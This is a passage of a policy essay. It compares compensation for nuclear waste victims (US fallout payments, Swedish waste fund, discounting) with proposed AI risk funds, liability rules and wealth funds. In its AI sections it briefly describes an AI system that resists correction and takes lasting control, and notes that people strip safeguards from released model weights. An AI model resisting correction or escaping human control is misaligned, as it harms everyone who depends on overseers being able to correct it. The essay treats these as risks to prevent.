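A driller who struck a canister would have less trouble showing the cause of his illness, because a very high dose makes people ill within hours or days. But the convention allows a court to refuse compensation to a grossly negligent victim if national law permits it. A driller who ignored a warning marker could therefore lose his claim, though one who had no way of knowing about the site should keep it.

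### Paying people without asking for proof

Some governments and employers compensate people who cannot prove what caused their harm. Since 1982, British nuclear employers and trade unions have run a scheme that makes part payments to workers with cancer when the probability that their work caused it is as low as 20 percent. The farmer would still receive nothing under such a scheme, because her probability is 3 percent.

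The United States went further in the Radiation Exposure Compensation Act of 1990. It covers people who lived downwind of nuclear weapons tests, took part in the tests or worked in the uranium industry. Downwind claimants have to show that they were in a listed area for long enough during a listed period and later developed a listed disease. Nobody calculates whether the fallout caused the disease. By the time the programme lapsed in June 2024, it had paid about $2.6 billion to more than 41,000 people or their families. Some of them would have fallen ill anyway, but paying them was necessary to reach those who wouldn't have.

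Congress renewed the Act in July 2025. It doubled the payment for people downwind of the tests to $100,000 and extended it to New Mexico, where the army exploded the first atomic bomb in July 1945. People there waited 80 years for coverage, and under the European rule their claims would have lapsed in 1975.

Whether people born later qualify depends on how the radiation reached them. For fallout, a claimant must have been present before the end of 1962, so nobody born after the tests can claim. The renewed Act also covers certain neighbourhoods in Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska, mostly because of waste from the wartime bomb programme. Claimants there must have spent at least two years in the area since the start of 1949. A woman born in 1990 who grew up beside a contaminated creek near St Louis can therefore qualify, even though workers left the waste there decades before her birth.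 She would receive $50,000, or her unreimbursed medical costs if they are higher.

This programme is probably the closest precedent for compensating the farmer. Officials need only an address, dates and a diagnosis. They do not ask whether the woman from St Louis would have been born without the bomb programme, so the non-identity problem never comes up. But the compensation programme accepts claims only until the end of 2027, so someone who falls ill in 2030 will get nothing unless Congress extends the deadline.

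The Act has no category for illness that a child inherits from an exposed parent. In Japan, children of atomic bomb survivors have challenged a similar exclusion. Japanese law gives people exposed in 1945 free medical care and allowances, including people who were in the womb at the time, but not children conceived later. In 2017 groups of these children sued the state in Hiroshima and Nagasaki for ¥100,000 each, arguing that parliament should have included them because radiation may have damaged the genes they inherited. The Nagasaki court rejected the claim in December 2022 and the Hiroshima court in February 2023, and two high courts upheld the decisions in 2024. The Nagasaki judges accepted that inherited effects could not be ruled out, but held that parliament was free to leave these children out of the law.

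The scientific evidence was against the plaintiffs, because long-running studies of about 77,000 children of survivors have found no clear increase in disease. The farmer would have a better case, since she drank the contaminated water herself.

In both countries, the victims got help because they could organise and vote, and their own government paid. The farmer's government might do the same for her, but then taxpayers in 2500 would pay, and the people who used the electricity would have contributed nothing.

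### Payments to the towns that take the waste

Nuclear programmes pay people for living near waste, but the payments go to people alive now. In 2009, while Östhammar and Oskarshamn were competing to host the Swedish repository, they agreed with SKB and the reactor owners on local investment worth SEK 1.5 to 2 billion. The municipality that lost would get 75 percent and the winner 25 percent. SKB chose Forsmark, in Östhammar, that June, so Oskarshamn was due the larger share. The reactor owners pay for this separately from the waste fund.

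The agreement gives the larger share of the money to the town that was not chosen, to make up for the jobs and construction contracts that the repository brings to Östhammar. This was a sensible way to keep both towns cooperating, but if the money were compensation for the danger from radiation, Östhammar would get more of it.

The American arrangement is more like a purchase. Under 1987 amendments, a state that agreed to host a repository would receive $10 million a year until the first spent fuel arrived and $20 million a year from then until closure, but had to pass a third of the money to local governments. The state also had to give up its right to object to the site, and Nevada never signed an agreement.

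These payments would have gone to people who put up with the traffic and the building work, and would have ended at closure, before the period in which the containers might fail. The Swedish investments also favour people living now, because a road or a school building lasts a few decades.

A town could share the money with later residents by investing it and spending only the return. If Östhammar had put SEK 500 million into a permanent fund earning 2 percent a year after inflation, it could spend SEK 10 million a year indefinitely, or around SEK 450 for each of its roughly 22,000 residents. Such a fund would not need to identify victims, because it would pay everyone who lives with the risk. But the payments would be small, and sick residents would receive no more than healthy ones.

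### Saving for a victim a thousand years away

Leaving money for distant victims looks extraordinarily cheap. At 1 percent interest after inflation, the sum needed today to provide $1 million in 1,000 years is

1,000,000 / 1.01^1000 ≈ $48.

At a discount rate of 2 percent a year, $1 million of harm 1,000 years from now is worth a quarter of a cent today. An economist who discounts this way will conclude that a death in the year 3000 hardly counts in a decision made now. By this reasoning, a government could leave the copper out of its waste canisters, save much of the SEK 15 billion that SKB expects to spend on them, and put a few thousand kronor in the bank to compensate anyone who is harmed.

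In *The Social Rate of Discount for Nuclear Waste Storage*, Schulze, Brookshire and Sandler (1981) compared ordinary cost-benefit analysis with utilitarian, libertarian and democratic ethics, and argued that the case for discounting depends on whether anyone actually pays compensation. The standard cost-benefit test approves a project if the winners gain enough that they *could* compensate the losers, even if they never do. A libertarian, who puts individual rights before the good of the whole, has no reason to accept this test, because a payment the losers never receive does not protect their rights.

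Parfit (1981), in *An Attack on the Social Discount Rate*, made a similar point about a policy that causes genetic deformities. If a large sum would adequately compensate each affected child, we must set aside almost all of it now for a child affected next year, but much less for a child affected in twenty years. This is a reason to worry less about the later child, but only because compensating her costs us less, since her deformity matters just as much. If we will not pay, perhaps because nobody can tell which deformities the policy caused, the reason no longer applies, but a planner who has built it into a discount rate may not notice and may go on counting the later child for less.

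Parfit wanted to drop the general discount rate and judge each reason for it separately. Distant harms may be less likely, or may fall on people richer than us, but neither likelihood nor wealth changes by a fixed percentage each year. The economist Kenneth Arrow described the related view that people should count equally whenever they live, and thought it had certainly influenced the rules for nuclear waste.

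Parfit's criticism does not apply to the Swedish discount curve, because the money is in the fund and SKB will spend it on tunnels and canisters. No money has been set aside for the victims of a leak. Even if a government did deposit $48 for the farmer's descendants, several conditions would have to be met before anyone received a real payment.

The deposit would have to survive. Germany's hyperinflation wiped out most savings in 1923, and the Bolsheviks repudiated Russia's national debt in 1918. Suppose the chance that a war, an inflation or a needy government destroys the fund is 1 percent a year. The chance that it lasts 1,000 years is then 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. The losses almost exactly cancel the interest:

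(1.01 × 0.99)^1000 ≈ 0.90.

The deposit needed to leave an average of $1 million in 1,000 years, at 1 percent annual growth, depends on the yearly chance that the fund is lost. If that chance is 1 percent, we would have to deposit $1.1 million today, and the victim would still almost certainly get nothing. If it is 0.1 percent, $130 is enough, but there is still a 63 percent chance that the money will be gone. No state fund has a record long enough to show which rate is closer.

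The money would also have to be worth something when it was paid out. An investment can grow by 1 percent a year for 1,000 years only if the economy behind it keeps growing too. If incomes grew as fast as the deposit, they would be 21,000 times higher than now. Someone on today's average world income of roughly $15,000 a year would earn more than $300 million, and the $1 million would be about a day's pay. To calculate the deposit that would give the victim a sum worth as much to her as $1 million is today, we have to subtract income growth from the interest rate. If returns exceed income growth by half a percentage point a year, the deposit has to be about $6,800. If the two are equal, it has to be the full $1 million.

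A small deposit made today would grow enough to compensate a victim in the year 3000 only if people had become so rich that they could easily pay for her treatment themselves. They might also be able to cure most cancers. If people were as poor as we are, or poorer, they would need our help, but the deposit would not have grown.

Somebody would also have to identify the victims. The American method, which pays anyone who lived in the right place and got the right disease, could work if the records survive, but it would also pay many people whom the waste had not harmed. If Posiva's rock movement gave cancer to twelve people in a thousand, the fund would have to pay about 410 of the thousand, or roughly 35 people for each real victim. At the Finnish dose limit it would have to pay about 1,000 for each one. Paying everyone in proportion to the probability that the waste caused their cancer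 would keep the total down, but each real victim would receive only 3 percent of her loss, or 0.1 percent at the dose limit.

Even a payment that overcame all these problems could only cover treatment and support a family. It could not compensate a person the cancer had killed.

A reserve would work best for the first century after closure. At 2 percent interest, paying $1 million in 100 years requires setting aside $138,000 today, which is enough money that somebody would guard it. Sweden could create such a reserve by keeping the operators' leftover money for a hundred years before returning it. The farmers of the 2190s could then claim from it, but they are the people least likely to need it, because the copper should have lost almost none of its thickness by then.

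## Checking whether AI risk resembles nuclear waste

Money set aside today would almost certainly never reach someone harmed by a repository in the year 3000. The argument for AI risk compensation avoids this difficulty because, under that argument, people who live with a danger would be paid whether or not it ever hurts them.

### A share for everyone at risk

Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, assume for the sake of argument that somebody will build superintelligent AI this century, meaning machines that far outperform people in almost every field. They expect such machines to create enormous wealth and some risk of human extinction. They argue that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share that risk, so fairness requires that she also get a commensurate share of the benefits if things go well.

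They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider arranging payment for people put at risk by someone else's activity, especially where nobody could pay them after a disaster because they would be dead or the company would have too little money. They also warn against applying the principle carelessly, because innovation often benefits outsiders too, and charging a company for the risks it imposes without crediting it for those benefits could be worse than ignoring both.

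A full payment would be very large. According to AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast episode, American regulators use a value of about $10 million per life when they weigh small risks of death. Suppose AI gives everyone alive a 1 percent chance of dying. The total owed is then

0.01 × $10 million × 8 billion people = $800 trillion,

or about ten times the world's output in 2017. Regulators in poorer countries use much lower values, but those would give the girl in Azerbaijan less than a girl in California for the same risk.

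No AI company could pay such a sum in advance. It could be paid only in the future that Bostrom and colleagues describe, where the economy has grown so much that sharing costs little. They calculate that if output reached 50 to 75 times its 2017 level, 5 percent of it would give everyone $40,000 a year. The girl would therefore get her money only if the danger had passed. A gamble can be fair to someone who gets nothing when it fails, if the prize is large enough, but normally that person would have to agree to it first.

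Others want to share AI's wealth for different reasons. Prospect reports that in June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a 50 percent levy on AI companies, payable to the US government in shares. He argues that AI is built on the work of creators in the US and around the world. His proposal gives American citizens a claim based on what people contributed, so it does nothing for the girl in Azerbaijan, whose claim is based on the risk she faces.

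The argument is much less clear for people not yet born. Bostrom and colleagues want compensation for "at least" everyone alive when the dangerous transition happens. Their recommendations also include anyone "who could be negatively affected by it", which would cover a child born later into a world that AI had damaged. But a child born after a transition that went well never faced the risk, so she has no claim to compensation under the fairness argument.

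One idea in the same paper closely resembles a waste fund. It concerns digital minds, which are computer programs that might have experiences and interests of their own. Society could require anyone who wants to create one to first set aside enough money to guarantee it an adequate life. As with the Swedish fee, whoever creates the obligation would pay before it falls due.

### What lawyers have borrowed from nuclear power

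Most proposals that apply nuclear law to AI copy its rules on accidents. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It groups them under the early years of a new technology, international security, international institutions and domestic safety rules. None of the groups is about waste, and liability appears under domestic safety.

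Her example for liability is Trout (2024), who proposes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that AI developers face liability rules much like those for reactor operators. Only the developer would be liable, whether or not it was at fault, and the law would cap its total liability and require insurance. The rules would apply to events that cause catastrophic losses or could easily have done so.

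The liability cap can help victims as well as developers. A company can never pay more than it has, so if the law sets the cap well above that and requires the company to insure up to it, victims get more than they would under unlimited liability. Trout thinks that raising the cap far above about $200 billion would make companies do less rather than take more care. He also argues that the most successful developers are likely to be those who most underestimate the danger. An insurance premium makes them pay for a risk they would otherwise ignore.

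Private insurance works only for losses that insurers can bear. For larger losses, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a government scheme that would charge developers a fee for each training run and spend the money on safety research. Trout acknowledges in a footnote that the government could not pay after an existential catastrophe either.

The compensation available for nuclear accidents is small next to the damage people fear from AI. According to *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026), the Paris Convention and the agreement that supplements it provide at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the state and €300 million from the member states together, or €1.5 billion in total. Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, roughly 10,000 times as much.

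Friedman would make the other leading AI companies cover whatever the responsible company could not pay, in proportion to how risky each is. This resembles the pool in which American reactor owners share the costs of an accident. Friedman's proposal gives companies a reason to watch one another, but even the whole industry could not pay $16 trillion. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers legislators a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes. *Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* proposes public insurance modelled on the Price-Anderson Act. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* sets out the objection that, with any public backing, taxpayers would bear the losses while private companies kept the profits.

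The law professor Gabriel Weil has a different answer to damage that nobody could pay for. He proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that courts add punitive damages when an AI system causes a small disaster that could have been much larger.

In Weil's example from the podcast, an AI system might kill a million people, with a probability of 1 in 10,000, or wipe out humanity, with a probability of 1 in a million. The expected deaths are

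0.0001 × 1 million + 0.000001 × 8 billion = 8,100.

At $10 million a life, the expected harm comes to $81 billion. A company should expect to pay that much for deploying the system, but it pays only if a smaller accident brings it to court. If the chance of such an accident is 10 percent, the damages must be $810 billion. If it is 1 percent, they must be $8.1 trillion, which is as impossible to collect as the damages for the catastrophe itself. Weil says current insurance policies stop at around $10 billion. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he accepts that liability works poorly for uninsurable risks that are unlikely to produce warning shots.

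These proposals would also help later generations by making developers more careful, but they would compensate only people who can sue. Under the nuclear conventions, most claims lapse after 10 or 30 years. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts that some AI harms will be harder to trace than radiation because they build up slowly and have many causes.

### A fee like the Swedish one

In *What Fälldin Knew*, Sara Eson, a former SKB employee, wants companies to pay for the harm AI leaves behind as part of the price of using it, just as the fee for Sweden's nuclear waste fund is part of the price of electricity. Her examples are hiring software that quietly rejects people from certain postcodes, ranking systems that make politics more hostile, and automation that harms workers and their towns.

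Eson traces the Swedish system to the Stipulation Act of 1977. Torbjörn Fälldin, a prime minister who opposed the expansion of nuclear power, made new reactors conditional on proof of a safe way to dispose of their waste. Many people in the industry thought he was simply trying to block new reactors, but to meet the condition the industry developed the copper canister design that SKB now plans to use at Forsmark. Eson wants a similar condition for AI, under which a company must show how it will handle the consequences before it can expand.

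In 1977 the Swedish nuclear industry had no accepted disposal method for spent fuel. This weakens a common objection to the comparison, that engineers know how to dispose of spent fuel and nobody knows how to make a superintelligent system safe. But the industry did know what it had to dispose of, and it could leave the fuel in pools while it worked on the problem. The nearest equivalent for AI would be to finish a model and not use it, which a company in a race has strong reasons to avoid.

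Eson also answers the objection that harm from AI is too diffuse to measure. She argues that an imperfect measure is enough, since governments already price carbon emissions and charge companies for packaging. But a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it, whereas the same amount of computing can produce a harmless translation tool or help somebody make a weapon.

### Three ways AI could harm later people

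Nuclear waste has six features that helped governments set up funds and promise safety. The table shows whether three dangers from AI share them. The first danger is that a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so anyone with a copy can run the model. The second is a lasting loss of control, in which AI systems make important decisions that people can no longer correct. The third is human extinction.

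| Nuclear waste has | Weights released for good | Lasting loss of control | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A physical residue with a known remedy | Copies remain, and nobody can recall them | No known remedy | Nobody left to apply one |
| A cost that engineers can estimate | Only a guess at the damage | No | No |
| A measurable output to charge for | Training, but not later use by others | Only beforehand | Only beforehand |
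| Slow and local harm | Sometimes slow, rarely local | Long-lasting but worldwide | Worldwide |
| Claimants who survive | Yes, in most cases | Yes, but perhaps no working courts | No |
| An identifiable payer | Often, though several companies may share the blame | Only beforehand | Only beforehand |

Released weights resemble nuclear waste most closely. They are a kind of residue, since they remain after the company has lost interest in them. According to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), developers who publish or leak weights will "in effect be unable to decommission" the systems that others build with them. *AI Debris* (2026) argues more broadly that even a retired system can go on affecting how people behave and make decisions. The protocol it proposes for tracing and repairing such effects could work for a company that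 controls its own system, but not for copies on other people's computers.

The danger from released weights is also harder to predict than the danger from spent fuel, which follows a known curve. An old model may become harmless as programmers fix the software flaws it can find. Or it may become more dangerous as computers get cheaper and people learn to remove its safeguards.

Estimating the cost is harder still. SKB can price a list of jobs, and even its total has more than doubled since 2001. No such list exists for AI, so an estimate has to cover both the damage and its probability. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn high interest but lose their money if a defined disaster happens. With no record of past losses, it assumes that investors would lose 2 percent a year on average and would ask for 10 to 14 percent in return.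 At that price, five large developers paying $10 million a year each would get $350 million to $500 million of cover in total. This is a sensible way to start a market, but the 2 percent is a guess, and the cover would be less than half a percent of the $125 billion in damage from Hurricane Katrina.

People harmed by a released model could usually sue, but it may be unclear whom to sue. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes a business that builds an agent on an open model, runs it in someone else's cloud and harms another company. Weil would let victims sue every company whose part in the harm was dangerous enough. Trout's rule would make the original developer pay for everything, which is simpler for the victim. That rule works better for large companies than for start-ups or university groups, which could publish dangerous weights and have no money to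 pay. Accident law with compulsory insurance fits released weights better than a waste fund does, because nobody can dispose of the weights and the victims are alive to claim.

Of the three, a lasting loss of control is the most like nuclear waste in that it could harm people born centuries later. In most other respects it is worse. Radioactivity declines by itself, and the rock around buried waste does not react to what engineers do, whereas a capable AI system might resist correction and could become more capable over time. There would be victims to compensate, but they would have to rely on courts and governments that had lost much of their power. The AI systems in control would also determine the value of a fund invested in shares and government bonds.

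After extinction, there would be no one to claim compensation, no one to pay it and no work to fund. Governments could act only beforehand, while they can still charge companies for their computing and spend the money. They could in principle pay people now alive in advance, and the Risk Compensation Principle seems best suited to this situation. Such payments would give nothing to people not yet born, because if the disaster happened they would never be born.

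### AI changes who is born sooner

Parfit's argument that a risky policy harms none of the people born because of it is weaker for nuclear waste in the first century or so, because how a country buries its spent fuel affects few people's daily lives and so has little effect on who is born. AI changes a great many people's daily lives, including their jobs, where they live, what they watch in the evening and when they go to bed.

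Suppose a decision changes the time at which a fraction f of couples conceive in each generation, scattered at random. After n generations, a person has 2^n − 1 couples among her ancestors since the decision, counting her own parents. The chance that she would have been born either way is about

(1 − f)^(2^n − 1).

After three generations, whether a particular person is born depends on seven couples, who are their parents, grandparents and great-grandparents. If careless burial of nuclear waste affects one couple in 2,000, 99.7 percent of the people in that generation would have been born anyway. If a decision about AI affects half of all couples, which may be too low an estimate, only 0.8 percent would have been born anyway.

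With nuclear waste, it helped to separate the decision to build reactors, which affects everyone, from the decision about how to treat the fuel, but the same separation does little for AI. Delaying a widely used model for six months of safety tests changes the daily lives of everyone who would have used it in that time, so even a purely precautionary choice alters who is born within a year or two.

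This sharply separates the compensation claims of people alive at about the time of the decision from those of people born later. The girl in Azerbaijan was already alive, so she can say that a reckless release left her worse off. Her daughter, born ten years later under a lasting loss of control, probably can't, although she would suffer from it for longer. Compensating everyone alive at the transition therefore looks less arbitrary, but it is a poor guide to who needs help. The American fallout programme pays people by address and illness. A similar programme that paid anyone living in the affected conditions would include the daughter, whether or not she would have existed without the release.

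### A duty to whoever is alive

We can prevent harm to future people without knowing who they will be. Third Bit's *What We Owe the Future* (2026), a blog post, argues that because they owe their existence to decisions made now, the case for obligations to them must rest on the conditions they will live in, not on harm to particular victims. Nuclear regulators already work this way, since their limits protect whoever lives near a repository.

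Sweden's limit for a nuclear waste repository works out to a cancer risk of about one in 14,000 over 70 years. A government could set a similar limit on the chance that an AI system kills or permanently disempowers the people alive at the time. In a 2023 survey that Friedman cites, the median expert put the chance that AI causes an extinction-level event at 5 percent, about 700 times the Swedish figure. The two figures measure different things, and the survey figure is an opinion, but it is hard to attribute so large a gap to those differences alone.

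The difficult part would be checking whether AI meets the limit. Posiva could at least calculate its releases and compare them with a limit. For AI, Friedman reports that Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, puts the risk of catastrophe at 10 to 25 percent, while Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, puts it above 50 percent. There is no accepted method for showing which estimate is closer, let alone that a new model adds a risk of less than one in a million. Prevention would still require something like a safety case, even though it doesn't require a named claimant.

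The duty to whoever is alive also has a gap, because it covers extinction less well than a lasting loss of control. After a loss of control, people would be living in bad conditions that somebody could have prevented. But if there are no future people, a promise that no future person will face more danger than people accept today is, strictly speaking, kept. To object on behalf of the unborn, one has to claim that it is bad if they never live. That claim is much more controversial, and Parfit's principle for populations of equal size can't settle it.

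The argument that later victims of risky AI have no complaint because they would never have existed without it also counts against risking extinction. If existence is a benefit large enough to cancel a complaint, extinction would withhold that benefit from an enormous number of people. The usual reply is that existing can benefit a person but never existing doesn't deprive anyone. This reply is coherent, though it is convenient for the person taking the risk.

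The eight billion people now alive are reason enough to prevent extinction, and unlike the owners of a reactor, they face the danger themselves. But their interests differ from those of later generations. Bostrom and colleagues note that superintelligent AI might greatly extend human life, so people who care about their own survival may want it soon. Suppose a woman has 40 years left, would have 80 if AI arrived quickly and safely, and would die if it went wrong. If she counts only her expected years, she breaks even at a 50 percent risk, since 0.5 × 80 = 40. Her grandchildren would get the same life extension from a slower and safer programme, so a risk limit based only on her preferences would be far too loose for them.

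## Drafting an AI risk fund on the nuclear pattern

Released model weights are the AI danger most like spent fuel, so a fund modelled on Sweden's is most likely to work for them. Anyone drafting one has to decide what the money is for, what to charge, how to set the sum, who holds it, when it can be paid out and who pays when it runs out.

### What the money is for

The closest AI equivalent to SKB's list of jobs is long-term defensive work. Once a developer publishes a model that can find flaws in software, hospitals, water companies and the volunteers who maintain free software have to fix those flaws faster for as long as copies of the model circulate. An agency could list that work, price it and check the results. It wouldn't need to identify victims, because more secure software protects everyone who uses it.

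The law should define this purpose narrowly. The American waste fund's narrow purpose kept it from paying damages. If an AI law promised retraining, research grants and compensation from the same account, the defensive work would compete with causes that more voters support.

### What to charge

A fee per kilowatt-hour suits nuclear power because each kilowatt-hour leaves roughly the same amount of spent fuel. Revenue is a worse guide to the danger from AI. A levy on revenue would fall mostly on companies that sell access to models on their own computers, though such a company may earn billions and leave nothing behind. It would mostly miss a company that publishes its weights for free, because the company may earn little from them even though the copies remain for good.

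The obvious correction is a charge for publishing the weights of a powerful model. Legislators would need to define "powerful", and the computing used in training is the easiest measure. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a bill by U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders, would cover developers of models trained with at least 10^25 operations, and the Treasury would adjust that threshold every year as training becomes more efficient. But computing measures a model's size better than its danger, and a national charge can't reach a foreign company whose weights anyone can download.

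A levy on revenue with a surcharge for publishing model weights is probably the best compromise, since tax authorities already audit revenue. The example below uses revenue alone to keep the arithmetic simple.

### The sum for defensive work

All the figures in this example are assumptions, chosen to show how the Swedish rule behaves:

- AI companies earn $100 billion a year in total, with no growth.
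- They pay a levy of 1 percent, or $1 billion a year, for 20 years.
- The fund starts empty and earns 2.5 percent a year after inflation, about the long-run rate in the Swedish calculation.
- The defensive work takes 2,000 engineers at $300,000 each, or $600 million a year, for 40 years.

A payment of $1 a year for n years has a value today of (1 − 1.025^−n) / 0.025. That is $15.59 for 20 years and $25.10 for 40. The levy is therefore worth $15.6 billion today, and the work costs 0.6 × 25.10 = $15.1 billion. The Swedish balance rule divides the cost not yet covered by the discounted output, which here is discounted revenue:

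15.1 / (100 × 15.59) = 0.97 percent.

So a levy of 1 percent is just enough. After 20 years the fund would hold about $10 billion, which would pay for the remaining 20 years of work.

The required levy depends heavily on revenue. Funding the same work would take a levy of under 0.4 percent if revenue grew by 10 percent a year, and 1.9 percent if revenue halved at the start. AI companies' sales are much harder to predict than reactors' output, so an AI levy would need a review every year, not every three years as in Sweden. The first rate should also be on the high side, in case the first cost estimate is too low, as Sweden's have been.

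### The sum for a rare disaster

Now suppose that the cost is a 1 percent chance, over the same 20 years, of a $10 trillion loss. The expected cost is 0.01 × $10 trillion = $100 billion. Treating that as a present value, the balance rule gives

100 / (100 × 15.59) = 6.4 percent.

The 1 percent levy would raise less than a sixth of the expected cost. If the chance were 1 percent each year, the expected cost would be $100 billion a year, and the levy would have to take all of the companies' revenue.

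Even a levy of 6.4 percent would not pay for the disaster. Funding the mean cost works for a repository because the programme consists of many jobs, and savings on some partly offset overruns on others, so the total should end up near the mean. But the disaster would either cost $10 trillion or not happen at all, so a fund of $100 billion would either cover 1 percent of the loss or not be needed.

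The Swedish test for guarantees fails more completely. It requires the fund and the guarantees together to cover the costs in 90 percent of simulated futures. The disaster never happens in 99 percent of them, so the cost there is zero and an empty fund with no guarantees passes.

| $ billion, present value | Defensive work | Chance of disaster | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | 15.1 | 100 | 115.1 |
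| Levy needed | 0.97% | 6.4% | 7.4% |
| Sum that covers 90 percent of futures | 19.9 | 0 | 20.1 |

The first column assumes that the cost of defensive work follows a bell curve with the 25 percent standard deviation that Riksgälden uses. The companies would have to guarantee the whole $19.9 billion at the start, because the fund is empty and the test assumes that they stop paying. Adding a possible $10 trillion disaster to the same simulation raises the required guarantee by only $0.2 billion. Sweden's other guarantee, for fees not yet paid, depends on the expected cost and might come to $100 billion, or 1 percent of the $10 trillion loss.

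A stricter test doesn't help much. European law requires insurers to hold enough capital to survive all but the worst year in 200. A disaster with a 1 percent chance over 20 years has about a one in 2,000 chance each year, so an empty fund could pass that test too. A test that covered 99.5 percent of futures over the full 20 years would require $10 trillion, a hundred years of the companies' revenue. Depending on the test, the fund would need either nothing or more than the companies could pay. The 90 percent test suits cost overruns, which come in all sizes, but not a rare disaster.

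The expected cost is more useful for deciding how much to spend on prevention. Spending the levy's entire $15.6 billion on safety work would save as much in expected losses as it cost if it lowered the chance of disaster from 1 percent to 0.84 percent. That is a small reduction to require, although nobody could measure it.

### Who holds it and what releases it

An AI fund that held shares in AI companies would repeat the mistake of Finland's loans to its power companies, because a serious AI accident would cut the value of the shares just when the fund needed the money. A separate agency that invests in other assets, as in Sweden, would avoid this.

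Sweden's nuclear waste fund keeps a separate account for each operator, but a common pool probably suits AI better. Several developers may release similar models, so an agency often couldn't tell which developer's model had made a particular repair necessary. AI start-ups also fail far more often than power companies. However, careful companies would subsidise careless ones unless the careless ones paid a higher rate.

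The Finnish rule, which releases money for finished work, is a better model than yearly votes in Congress. An AI law could let the agency pay for any job on a published plan once an outside inspector had confirmed that the repair worked. If the law also covered victims, it would need criteria that officials could check, like the addresses, dates and illnesses in the American fallout programme. Officials could list an attack and the hospitals it disabled, but a slow harm with many causes would be much harder to list.

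### Who pays when it runs out

In Sweden, if nuclear operators cannot cover their waste costs, their parent companies pay, and then the state. Many AI developers have no parent company, and a guarantee backed by their own shares would lose its value in the accident it was meant to cover. A bank guarantee or outside insurance is safer, and the largest companies could probably arrange one for sums around $20 billion.

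Nobody could guarantee $10 trillion, which is about two years of all US federal revenue. A law should state the limit on compensation, since American taxpayers learned the size of their nuclear waste bill only through decades of lawsuits. For losses above that limit, people's only real protection is a regulator that can stop a dangerous model before its release.

### From the Windfall Clause to wealth funds

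In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company promises to give away part of its profits if they ever become enormous. In their illustrative schedule, a company owes nothing until its yearly profit passes 0.1 percent of world output, now more than $100 billion. The share rises to 50 percent on profits above 10 percent of world output. Companies might accept the contract early, while such profits still seem unlikely. But no collateral backs the promise, and a company that did earn 10 percent of world output could afford to fight the contract in court. The money was meant to benefit humanity broadly, with no fixed share for later generations.

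Most proposals from 2026 involve a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Such a fund holds government savings for citizens' current and future needs (Fortune, 2026). Under Sen. Bernie Sanders's bill, companies with more than $200 million a year in AI receipts would issue new shares until the Treasury held half of each company. Congress could pay out 5 percent of the fund's average market value each year to Americans, in cash or through services such as health care and housing. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, puts the payment at more than $1,000 a person.

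That would take $350 billion a year, and the bill forbids any payout that requires selling the shares. Sanders therefore expects the money to come from dividends, though he concedes that many AI companies make no profit, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). The fund would own half the shares, so the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in total dividends. If they paid 1 percent of their value, roughly what large American companies pay on average, each person would get about $200.

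The ban on selling would also help later generations. People born in 2060 would have the same claim as people alive now, because the fund would still hold the shares. Alaska's oil fund, one of the bill's precedents, already makes a yearly payment to state residents, though the amount fell from $3,284 in 2022 to $1,000 in 2025. But Congress could repeal the ban, and it would have to approve each year's payout, as it does for the Nuclear Waste Fund.

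OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a Public Wealth Fund. According to a passage quoted in Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*, the fund would make diversified, long-term investments in AI companies and in firms that use their products, and the returns could go directly to citizens. A diversified fund would survive an AI accident better than Sanders's. But the paper leaves governments and AI companies to work out how to fill it, whereas the Swedish fund's design includes a fee. The Decoder reports that the paper separately recommends corporate taxes on AI earnings and higher capital gains taxes for top earners.

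Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* links its recommendations to how badly AI disrupts the job market. According to The Decoder, it proposes investment accounts opened at birth when unemployment is around 5 percent, and considers AI wealth funds only when unemployment passes its historic high. The accounts are the clearest rule for later generations in any of these plans, since every child born under the scheme would get one. Unlike Sweden's fund, the wealth fund would begin collecting after the damage. Unemployment is also a poor trigger for the risks discussed here, because a released model could help someone attack a water system in a year of full employment.

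### The liability bills

Liability laws collect no money before harm occurs. The AI LEAD Act would let people sue developers over defective design or failure to warn, in some cases without proving fault, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025). The law firm Barnes & Thornburg describes a Senate proposal that would cover financial loss and psychological anguish as well as injury, and would make waivers of these rights in contracts unenforceable. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue, according to Wu's *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (2026). Victims born after a model's release would usually be third parties, since they had no dealings with the company that released it.

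The draft SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined in November 2026, goes furthest. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Government evaluators would test models inside the companies, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists civil penalties and emergency powers but no fund.

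Later generations would gain more from the bill's safety standards than from its liability rule. The standards would protect whoever is alive, whereas a victim in 2080 could collect damages only if the developer still existed and had the money. Swedish-style guarantees would partly solve this problem, at least for ordinary losses. Most of the bill's measures would take effect only after 18 months.

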